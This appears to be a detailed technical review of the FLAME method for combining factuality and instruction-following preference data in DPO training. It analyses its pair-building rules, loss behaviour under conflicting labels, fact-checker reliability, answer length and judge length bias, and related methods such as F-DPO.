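Suppose the model writes four answers to a fact-based prompt, with these invented scores. The last column is a composite score, $g(y) + 5f(y)$, which the paper tests as an alternative.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Factual precision | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 3.67 | 0.8 | 7.67 |
| C | 2.67 | 0.9 | 7.17 |
| D | 3.33 | 0.4 | 5.33 |

In the instruction-following pair, A is preferred to C because A has the highest helpfulness rating and C has the lowest. In the factuality pair, C would be preferred to D because C has the highest precision and D has the lowest. But the helpfulness ratings of C and D differ by 0.67, so FLAME drops that pair.

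In the only pair left from this prompt, the preferred answer has half its claims wrong, while the rejected one has a tenth wrong. Answer B, which most users would probably want, appears in no pair because it is second best on both measures. FLAME relies on factuality pairs from other prompts to counteract cases like this.

One alternative is to compare every answer with every other, as Tian and colleagues did. Lin and colleagues tested a version that keeps a pair if the precision scores differ by at least 0.2 and the helpfulness ratings by no more than 0.5. Only two of the six possible pairs pass:

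| Pair | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.3 | B preferred |
| A and C | 1.33 | 0.4 | dropped |
| A and D | 0.67 | 0.1 | dropped |
| B and C | 1.00 | 0.1 | dropped |
| B and D | 0.33 | 0.4 | B preferred |
| C and D | 0.67 | 0.5 | dropped |

B is the preferred answer in both surviving pairs. B also has the highest composite score, so it is paired with D, which has the lowest. Precision is weighted by 5, so an extra 0.1 of precision makes up for half a point of helpfulness, which is why C outranks A. In this example, both alternatives produce more useful pairs than FLAME's own rule.

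### What DPO does when the signals disagree

The two sets can contradict each other. If one answer scores 3.67 for helpfulness and 0.5 for precision, and another scores 3.33 and 0.8, the first may be preferred in the instruction-following pair and the second in the factuality pair. The 0.5 rule limits such reversals to prompts where all four helpfulness ratings are within a third of a point of each other.

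Lin and colleagues do not analyze this case. The following explanation is based on the DPO loss, not on their experiments.

Take two answers to one prompt, $a$ and $b$, and suppose that a share $p$ of the labels that training draws for them favors $a$. Let $m = h(a) - h(b)$ be the gap between their log-ratios . The average loss on these two answers is

$$L(m) = -\,p \log \sigma(\beta m) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

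Its derivative is simple:

$$L'(m) = \beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta m) - p\big]$$

The loss falls as long as $\sigma(\beta m)$ is below $p$ and rises once it is above, so it is lowest where the two are equal:

$$\sigma(\beta m) = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived the same condition for the ideal model under RLHF, with $p$ as the probability that a person prefers $a$. Here, $p$ mixes two criteria, and under DPO this is indistinguishable from raters disagreeing about one criterion.

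With $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap for several values of $p$ is:

| Share of labels favoring $a$ | Best gap $m$ | Loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 0.325 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 0 |

If the labels split evenly, the best gap is zero. The loss is then lowest when the model favors $a$ over $b$ exactly as much as the reference model does, and it stays at its starting value of 0.693. Contradictory labels therefore cancel out, and DPO does not find a compromise between the answers. The model can learn to write something like B only if B, or an answer with similar qualities, is the preferred answer in some pair.

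$p$ also depends on how often training draws from each set. Suppose the same two answers appear once in each set, ranked in opposite order. If training pools all the pairs, $p$ is 0.5 and the labels cancel. If half of the draws come from each set, training uses the factuality pair about 5.6 times as often as the instruction-following pair. The more accurate answer then gets 85% of the labels, and the best gap is 17 in its favor. The sampling method, which the paper describes in a single phrase, can therefore determine which of the two preferences the model learns.

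Experiments with disagreeing raters fit this account. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained a model with DPO on a mixture of majority and minority opinions, and tracked the gap between preferred and rejected answers during training. The model moved towards the majority and had difficulty learning the minority's preferences.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) counted such conflicts in two public datasets that label each pair on several criteria. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness favored different answers in more than half of the pairs. In HelpSteer, with three to five criteria, more than 10% of pairs had conflicts, and the share rose with the number of criteria. FLAME uses different criteria, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often those conflict.

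Most conflicts in FLAME are probably less direct than a reversed pair. If the preferred answer is usually the longer one in the instruction-following pairs and the shorter one in the factuality pairs, the two sets push length in opposite directions even if no pair of answers appears in both. The calculation above then applies roughly to length, with $p$ as the share of draws that favor the longer answer.

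But the model's response depends on the prompt, so it can learn to vary length from one prompt to another. Because factuality pairs exist only for fact-based prompts, the model can learn to be careful in biographies while still writing stories at length. It can also learn to give many details about a famous person and few about an obscure one. This is the main reason to expect combined tuning to do better than a fixed compromise between the two signals.

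### Does the choice of pairs matter?

Lin and colleagues varied how they built the factuality pairs and kept the instruction-following pairs in training. The win rates below are against the model trained only on instruction-following pairs, and the FActScores are for the same 183 people as in the pilot. Dashes mark numbers the paper does not report.

| Factuality pairs | Number of pairs | Win rate | FActScore | True / false claims |
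|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME's rule: highest against lowest precision | 3,315 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| All pairs that pass both thresholds | 5,126 | 50.7 | 45.0 | – |
| Highest against lowest composite score | 6,340 | 50.1 | 45.1 | – |
| FLAME's rule on all prompts, not only fact-based ones | – | 46.8 | 46.8 | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| FLAME's rule, scoring only fact-based sentences | – | 51.3 | 42.9 | 25.5 / 36.8 |

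(The paper gives the first FActScore as 45.0 in one table and 44.9 in another.)

The first three rows show almost the same results. Comparing all pairs produced 55% more factuality pairs, and the composite score nearly doubled the number of these pairs, but FActScore rose by at most 0.1. The win rates were lower, but the differences are too small to support the paper's claim of a slight loss of instruction-following ability.

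A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the difference between 51.7 and 50.1 could easily be due to chance. The authors ran no significance tests because they considered them unsuitable for win rates. But a win rate is an average over prompts, so its sampling error is easy to estimate. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

These results do not show the advantage over FLAME's rule that both alternatives appeared to have in the worked example. Prompts like that one may be rare, or the extra pairs may contain little new information because they come from the same four answers. A composite score of helpfulness and precision did about as well as separate rankings, at least for building the factuality pairs.

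The paper also did not test the 0.5 rule on its own. The composite version removes the rule but also changes the ranking.

#### Which prompts get factuality pairs

Applying the factuality signal to every prompt had a larger effect, raising FActScore from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowering the win rate from 51.7 to 46.8. The biographies contained on average five fewer false claims and two fewer true ones, so the model became more precise partly by saying less.

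The drop in win rate makes sense for prompts like the story about a pig who goes to the moon, which the SFT model classified as not fact-based. Wikipedia supports few statements about the pig, so the version with the fewest unsupported details would tend to get the checker's highest score. DPO would then train the model to write duller stories.

The change may have a second explanation. If Lin and colleagues pooled the pairs before sampling, creating factuality pairs for every prompt also gave the factuality signal a larger share of training. Some of the change would then come from that larger share rather than from applying the signal to the wrong prompts. This explanation fails if they drew half of the pairs from each set. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

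Classifying prompts also helped in the SFT stage, where it improved both win rate and FActScore, whereas in the DPO stage it increased helpfulness but reduced precision somewhat. Without classification, each SFT prompt's training answer was equally likely to come from a human or from the pretrained model. The resulting model had a 47.6% win rate against the ordinary SFT model and a FActScore of 48.4. With classification, the win rate was 51.2% and the FActScore was 49.5.

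#### Which sentences get checked

Like FActScore, FLAME's checker can misclassify harmless phrases as unsupported claims, such as "Of course." at the start of an answer about the Commodore 64. Lin and colleagues therefore had the SFT model pick out the sentences with factual content and scored only those.

FActScore fell to 42.9, barely above the 42.3 of the model trained without any factuality pairs, and false claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography. The authors blame the sentence classifier. It correctly skipped "Of course.", but it also skipped the statement that the Commodore 128 succeeded the Commodore 64, a factual claim that should have been checked.

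Such mistakes bias training as well as adding random noise. If the classifier skips a sentence, a false claim in it doesn't lower the answer's score. DPO therefore gets no factuality signal against errors in the kinds of sentence the classifier tends to skip. Checking a few polite phrases unnecessarily seems to do less harm than leaving real claims unchecked.

### How reliable are the factuality labels?

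To test the checker, Lin and colleagues ran it on model answers in which human annotators had already marked the errors. They ranked the answers by the number of errors the checker found and by the number the humans found, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of answer pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

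| Model that checks | Unit checked | Tau with 5 passages | Tau with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama 7B | claim | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| The 70B SFT model | claim | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 7B | sentence | 0.20 | 0.25 |

FLAME uses the best of these, with a $\tau$ of 0.34. Ignoring ties, the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. The checker therefore agrees with the human count on 67% of pairs and puts about one in three in the wrong order. Checking whole sentences instead of claims would raise the error rate to about three in eight, which supports breaking answers into claims first. The larger model did slightly worse than the 7B one, so model size was not the main limit.

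The one-in-three figure is only a rough guide to the share of wrong labels in FLAME's factuality pairs. The test compared answers to different prompts by number of errors, whereas FLAME compares answers to the same prompt by precision. Longer answers usually contain more errors, so two rankings by error count can agree partly because both reflect length, which would make the checker look more accurate than it is.

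FLAME pairs the best of four answers with the worst, and a large difference in precision is easier to judge correctly than a small one. But FLAME sets no minimum difference, so the ranking in some pairs may depend on a single disputed claim.

If the errors are random, they weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and that perfect labels would favor an answer with share $p_0$. The share in the noisy data is then

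$$p = p_0(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p_0)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p_0 - \tfrac12\right)$$

When a third of the labels are wrong, the average preference for the better answer shrinks to about a third of its size, but the labels still favor that answer overall. If perfect labels would always favor one answer, the noisy ones would favor it only 67% of the time, and the best gap at $\beta = 0.1$ would be about 7. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of pairs if the model learns general habits rather than memorizing individual labels. Training on each factuality pair nearly five times increases the risk of memorization.

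In practice, DPO tolerates a fair number of random label errors. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) deliberately flipped some of the labels in the Plasma Plan dataset. With 10% flipped, the DPO model beat Google's PaLM 2-L on 83.0% of prompts. With 30% flipped, it still won on 79.6%, compared with 47.7% for the SFT model.

The loss is larger when measured by preference accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model orders correctly. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that this fell from 63.6% with the original labels to 55.2% with 40% of them flipped, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained with many wrong labels can evidently still get better at writing answers that a judge likes, but it learns less about which of two given answers is better.

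Neither experiment covers systematic errors, which are the more serious problem for a fact checker. If the checker keeps making the same mistake, training on more pairs will reinforce it in the model.

FLAME's reliance on ten Wikipedia passages per prompt is a likely source of such mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against web search results and the person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A checker limited to Wikipedia could therefore reject many true claims that Wikipedia omits. An answer that repeats the best-known facts about a person would then score higher than one that adds true but less familiar details, and DPO would train the model to leave those details out.

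## What the combination did to length, detail and helpfulness

Compared with factuality-only tuning, combined tuning made Llama-2 70B's answers longer and more detailed, and the judge preferred them more often. But it added more false claims than true ones, so precision fell on all three factuality tests.

Lin and colleagues ran DPO three times from the same ordinary SFT model: on instruction-following pairs, on factuality pairs and on both. GPT-4 Turbo judged their AlpacaEval answers, always against those of the model trained only on instruction-following pairs, which therefore scores 50. The first factuality test is the 183 biographies from the pilot. The second, Alpaca Fact, consists of the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that the SFT model classified as fact-based, and the third, FAVA, has 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources. The win rates and FActScores were:

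| Training after ordinary SFT | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, Alpaca Fact | FActScore, FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 50.0 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Factuality pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |

The average answer contained these numbers of true and false claims:

| Training after ordinary SFT | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
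|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| Both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 |

FActScore normally penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues left the penalty out because they assumed AlpacaEval would already penalize answers with little detail. The penalty would probably have changed little, since answers in every row average at least 35 claims.

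They also measured average response length:

| Training after ordinary SFT | AlpacaEval | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 897 | 1,221 | 969 | 912 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 | 1,540 |
| Factuality pairs | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 | 1,104 |
| Both | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 | 1,422 |

The paper gives no unit, but these are almost certainly characters, since its sample biographies are around 1,000 characters long.

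### What the extra length contained

The combined model's answers were 20 to 29% longer than the factuality-only model's. Subtracting the factuality-only model's claim counts from the combined model's gives the net change in claims that came with the extra length.

| Combined minus factuality-only | Extra length | Extra true claims | Extra false claims | Share of extra claims that are true | Change in FActScore |
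|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 20% | 3.9 | 6.4 | 38% | −2.2 |
| Alpaca Fact | 28% | 5.6 | 9.7 | 37% | −3.2 |
| FAVA | 29% | 7.1 | 7.4 | 49% | −1.5 |

In every test, the extra claims were less accurate than the factuality-only model's average claim, so precision fell. These figures are differences between averages, so we can't tell from them which sentences the combined model added. The measured shares of true claims may also be too low, because a longer answer is more likely to include correct details that Wikipedia omits.

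Dividing the claim counts by length shows what each signal changed. The cells below give true and false claims per 1,000 characters.

| Training after ordinary SFT | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following pairs | 16.5 / 23.4 | 14.4 / 21.8 | 18.2 / 17.4 |
| Factuality pairs | 17.0 / 20.5 | 14.7 / 15.9 | 18.1 / 14.4 |
| Both | 17.0 / 21.7 | 15.1 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 16.4 |

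All three models stated true claims at nearly the same rate, so the combined model gave more detail than the factuality-only model mainly because it wrote more. The rate of false claims varied much more. It was lowest with factuality pairs alone, highest with instruction-following pairs alone, and in between with both.

In biographies, the combined model's longer answers contained 3.9 more true claims but also 6.4 more false ones. They are better only if a false claim does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. This threshold is about the same on Alpaca Fact and close to 1 on FAVA.

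The ranking by $F_1$ score, which combines precision with recall, also depends on how many true claims a complete answer needs. If we treat the averages as though they described a single answer, the factuality-only model scores higher when the answer needs up to about 20 true claims, and the combined model scores higher when it needs 22 or more.

The judge clearly favored the combined model over the factuality-only model. Against the instruction-following-only model, their win rates were 51.7% and 40.8%. This 10.9-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Lin and colleagues did not compare the two models directly, but the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate. The win rates correspond to odds of 1.07 and 0.69. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1.55, so the combined model would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

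### What the factuality pairs removed

Adding factuality pairs to the instruction-following pairs reduced detail very little. The combined model made 13 to 17% fewer false claims than the model trained only on instruction-following pairs. It made about 4% fewer true claims on biographies and FAVA and 1% more on Alpaca Fact.

Writing less explains only part of this. In biographies, the net reduction was 4.7 false claims and 0.9 true ones, so false claims made up 84% of it. If the model had dropped claims at random, that share would have been 59%, the same as the share of false claims in the longer answers.

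The win rate hardly changed either. It was 51.7 on 805 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 55, so it cannot be distinguished from 50. This suggests that the factuality pairs did not noticeably reduce helpfulness, but it does not show that they improved it.

To see whether the combined model does better than a simple compromise between the two signals, we can compare it with a mixture that sends some prompts at random to the factuality-only model and the rest to the instruction-following-only model. The mixture's averages would lie on a straight line between the two models' averages. The table below uses the share of prompts at which the mixture makes exactly as many false claims as the combined model.

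| Test | Share sent to the factuality-only model | True claims, mixture | True claims, combined model | Win rate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 42% | 22.6 | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| Alpaca Fact | 38% | 20.9 | 23.1 | 46.5 |
| FAVA | 32% | 25.5 | 27.1 | 47.0 |

Training one model on both factuality and instruction-following preferences worked better than randomly alternating between two models, each trained on one of them. With the same number of false claims, the combined model gives one to two more true claims per answer, and its win rate of 51.7 is about five points higher.

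A better system would send only the fact-based prompts to the factuality-only model, keeping that model's higher precision on factual questions without affecting the other answers. About 30% of AlpacaEval prompts are fact-based. If the factuality-only model's win rate on those prompts equals its overall 40.8, this system would score about 47. The paper doesn't report win rates for fact-based prompts alone, so the actual score could be higher or lower. The developer would also have to run two 70B models instead of one.

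The combined model seems to have learned a version of this distinction. On Alpaca Fact, its answers were 4% shorter than the instruction-following-only model's. Alpaca Fact is part of AlpacaEval, and subtracting it leaves 564 prompts, on which answers averaged about 1,450 characters for the combined model and 1,420 for the instruction-following-only model. The factuality pairs, which came only from fact-based prompts, thus shortened answers to factual questions but not to other prompts.

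### Did factuality-only tuning make the model less helpful?

Factuality-only DPO raised the win rate from the SFT model's 27.1 to 40.8. By the same Bradley–Terry calculation as before, the tuned model would beat the SFT model on about 65% of prompts. Lin and colleagues write that tuning for factuality alone degrades instruction following, but in their results the tuned model looks worse only when compared with the models that had also trained on instruction-following pairs.

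Factuality-only tuning made answers 29% longer on AlpacaEval, 23% longer on Alpaca Fact and 21% longer on FAVA. Only biographies became shorter, by about 5%. Testing only on biographies could therefore give the impression that factuality training makes all answers shorter.

Although answers on Alpaca Fact became longer, the average number of claims in them fell from 45.7 to 36.5. False claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0, while true claims rose slightly.

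Lin and colleagues do not explain why factuality pairs made the model more helpful. The labels probably didn't cause this directly, since the 0.5 rule kept the two answers in each pair close in helpfulness. Training the model on its own better answers may have made it less likely to produce obviously bad ones. For example, when asked for actors who started on Broadway, the SFT model gave a bare list of names, then repeated John Turturro, John Cusack and a few others until it reached the length limit. The paper includes no answer from the factuality-only model, so it is unclear whether that model avoided such loops.

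Another possibility is that the judge favored the extra length. On the 564 AlpacaEval prompts that were not fact-based, the average answer grew by about a third, from roughly 870 to 1,150 characters, even though the factuality pairs contained no prompts of this kind.

The comparison with the combined model is not entirely fair, because the factuality-only model trained on much less varied data, with 3,315 different pairs compared with 21,769. Both runs were equally long, so on average the factuality-only run used each pair almost ten times, while the combined run used each factuality pair at most about five times.

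Part of the 10.9-point gap in win rate may therefore come from training on more prompts with fewer repeats, rather than from the helpfulness ratings. Training on about 20,000 factuality pairs would help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not run this test.

### Starting from the factuality-aware SFT model

The full FLAME method also changes the SFT stage, replacing human answers to fact-based prompts with answers from the pretrained model. The win rates below are still against the model that started from ordinary SFT and was trained only on instruction-following preferences.

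| Training after factuality-aware SFT | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, Alpaca Fact | FActScore, FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 50.4 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| Both | 51.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

The true and false claims per answer were:

| Training after factuality-aware SFT | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
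| None | 19.9 / 19.5 | 18.3 / 27.7 | 19.3 / 22.4 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 24.0 / 28.7 | 21.6 / 28.8 | 25.4 / 22.0 |
| Both | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

Here, adding factuality pairs to the instruction-following pairs increased detail. True claims rose by 8 to 14%, while false claims fell by 11% on Alpaca Fact and barely changed on the other two tests. When training started from the ordinary SFT model, the same addition mainly reduced false claims. The paper does not explain the difference, and each row comes from one training run, so some of it could be chance.

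The paper's main result compares the full method with ordinary SFT followed by instruction-following pairs. FActScore on biographies rose by 5.6 points, from 42.3 to 47.9, with no loss in win rate. But the model gained 4.0 of those points from the new SFT stage followed by instruction-following pairs alone. The factuality pairs contributed more on the other tests, adding 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained on Alpaca Fact and 3.9 of the 6.0 on FAVA.

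The full method scored slightly higher than factuality-only tuning from the ordinary SFT model on all three tests, and its answers contained 31 to 45% more true claims. But the two models had different starting points, and Lin and colleagues did not try factuality-only tuning from the factuality-aware SFT model, so this comparison can't show whether adding an instruction-following signal lowers precision.

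That missing run, factuality-only tuning of the factuality-aware model, could well have been more precise than the full method. Factuality-only tuning of the ordinary SFT model added 2.4 points on biographies, 9.6 on Alpaca Fact and 3.5 on FAVA. If it added as much to the factuality-aware model, the scores would be about 52, 51 and 58. The full method scored 47.9, 48.7 and 58.9, which is lower on the first two tests.

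None of these models was as precise on biographies as the pretrained Llama-2 70B, which scored 53.1 when given five sample biographies in its prompt. It made only 13.5 false claims per biography, but also only 15.3 true ones. Llama-2-Chat 70B was at the other extreme, with a win rate of 66.2, a FActScore of 33.2 and 43.6 false claims per biography. So FLAME stayed as helpful as a fairly weak comparison model, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work as well on a model as helpful as Llama-2-Chat. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether a trade-off would appear in larger-scale training.

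Other abilities changed little. Compared with ordinary SFT and instruction-following pairs, the full method lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 59.3% to 58.2% on grade-school math. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### A rare actress and a famous actor

The paper prints biographies from the ordinary SFT model, the same model after instruction-following DPO, and the full FLAME model. One subject is Marianne McAndrew, an actress with little coverage on Wikipedia, and the other is Ji Sung, a well-known South Korean actor.

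According to Lin and colleagues, the instruction-following model wrote a detailed biography of McAndrew with many errors, while FLAME gave less detail. FLAME's biography was only modestly shorter, at roughly 1,000 characters against 1,200. But the instruction-following model named two husbands and gave the years of both weddings, while FLAME wrote that she "was married twice and had two children", which leaves less to get wrong. A model can therefore make fewer false claims by becoming vaguer, as also happened in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*.

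FLAME's answer about McAndrew still included guesses, such as an exact date of birth that differed from the instruction-following model's and a later job as a real estate agent. All three models gave the wrong year for her best-known film, *Hello, Dolly!*, which came out in 1969.

All three biographies of Ji Sung were detailed and mostly correct. FLAME described some of his roles, while the instruction-following model offered general praise for his dedication and his fans. Both gave his date of birth as February 29, 1977, which does not exist because 1977 was not a leap year. The SFT model gave February 27.

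These examples are consistent with the hope that a model can learn to say less about people it knows little about. But they cover only two people, and the paper does not break down claim counts by how well known the subject is. It also doesn't include a biography from the factuality-only model, so we can't tell from these examples what the instruction-following signal added.

### How much of the helpfulness was length?

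The factuality-only model's AlpacaEval answers were 21% shorter than the answers they were compared with. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so length may partly explain its win rate of 40.8. Length does not explain the combined model's 51.7, because its answers were on average only four characters longer than those they were compared with.

According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, the judge that Lin and colleagues used picked the longer one 65% of the time. That is about as often as the human annotators it was meant to imitate, who did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority choice of human annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single human did (65.7%).

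#### Removing length from the win rate

Even if humans share the preference, it makes the score easy to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or with as much detail as possible. Compared with its normal answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers model $m$ to the comparison model $b$ on prompt $x$:

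$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term measures the models' general quality. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The third term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other, and $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty.

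The length-controlled win rate is the fitted regression's average prediction over all prompts, with the length term set to zero.

As a rough illustration, a win rate of 40.8% corresponds to log-odds of −0.37. If the length term accounts for −0.20 of this, removing it leaves −0.17, or a win rate of about 46%.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

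Length control can score short answers too highly. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strong ones at normal length. A simple version of the method then raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2. The method also does not remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that learned to obey length limits, and its length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 when only the requested length changed.

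#### What length control might do to FLAME's results

Lin and colleagues report only win rates that are not corrected for answer length. On AlpacaEval's March 2024 leaderboard, this correction raised the win rates of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Mistral Medium and a Samba model by 4.5 to 10.1 points. Their answers were 73 to 77% as long as the comparison model's. The factuality-only model's answers were 79% as long as its opponent's, and a correction of the same size would raise its win rate from 40.8% to between 45 and 51%, closing about half or more of the gap to 50%.

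This is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses a different comparison model and a slightly different judging method, and those three models had a somewhat larger length gap to correct. Still, it makes the helpfulness advantage over factuality-only tuning much less certain than it looks from the ordinary win rates.

Newer judges still tend to favor longer answers more than humans do. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs that human annotators had also compared. Many of the prompts came from AlpacaEval. Ten judges chose the longer answer more often than humans did, and on average they chose it 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for humans. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was practically zero when the answers were within 25% of each other in length, but it was 9.1 percentage points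 when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

The average length ratio between FLAME's instruction-following-only and factuality-only answers was 1.27, near the lower end of that range. If FLAME's judge behaved similarly, it may not have favored length much more than a human would on typical prompts. The paper reports only averages, however, so individual pairs could differ much more in length.

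Other tests show that the effect depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these pairs ties. Each model's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better on one dataset, even among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge.

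#### When longer answers deserve to win

When an answer is longer because it tells the user more, length control may remove credit that the answer deserves. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) addresses this by dividing an answer's appeal into length-independent "desirability" and length-dependent "information mass". *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes that paper as finding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

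In FLAME, the combined model's longer answers contained 20 to 36% more true claims than the factuality-only model's, so some of its higher win rate was probably deserved. But they also contained 27 to 51% more false claims, and a judge that doesn't check facts may count those as information too. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, automatic judges may favor style over factuality. A reader who noticed the errors might have preferred the factuality-only model more often than GPT-4 Turbo did.

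It is hard to tell from human ratings how much of the gain came from better answers rather than longer ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred outputs written to be excellent over weaker ones 70.3% of the time, but the excellent output was also longer in almost all of the pairs. When the researchers generated new versions in which the weaker output was longer, the same annotators preferred the excellent one only 43.7% of the time. Averaging the two figures to balance length gives 57%, which leaves about a third of the original advantage over 50%. The researchers caution that this does not isolate a bias toward length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting the outputs may have changed their quality.

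Reporting both standard and length-controlled win rates at least shows whether a conclusion depends on length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) calculates both from the same verdicts for Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark judged by a language model, so the length-controlled score requires no new judging. For FLAME, the most useful additions would be length-controlled scores and a direct comparison of the combined and factuality-only models on the 241 fact-based prompts, where the two differed most in how many false claims they made.

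## Putting both signals into one label, score or loss

FLAME ranks the same answers twice and runs DPO on both sets of pairs, which can conflict. Other methods combine factuality and helpfulness into a single label or score for each answer or pair before training. This avoids contradictory pairs but requires deciding in advance how much weight to give factuality relative to other qualities.

### Letting truth overrule preference

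A person who asks for the capital of Australia may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra", and training on that preference with DPO would make the false answer more likely. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), which starts from ordinary preference pairs and gives each answer a yes-or-no factuality label. The label covers the whole answer, so an answer with one error in twenty claims gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

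| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What F-DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Ordinary DPO |
| False | False | Ordinary DPO |
| True | False | DPO with a margin |
| False | True | Swaps the two answers, then DPO with a margin |

The margin is a constant $\lambda$ that F-DPO subtracts from the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\Delta\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

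After any swap, $\Delta$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 otherwise.

The pairs came from Skywork Reward-Preference, a collection of about 80,000. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and a language model rewrote some of the correct ones to contain two or three plausible errors. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with a true answer preferred to a false one, 15,000 with two true answers and 10,000 with two false ones. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were swapped. All seven models in the study were trained on this dataset, whereas FLAME trains a model on its own answers.

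### What a margin of 100 does

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 100$. To see what this does, take the derivative of one pair's loss with respect to $m$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\,\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\lambda\Delta - m\,]\big)$$

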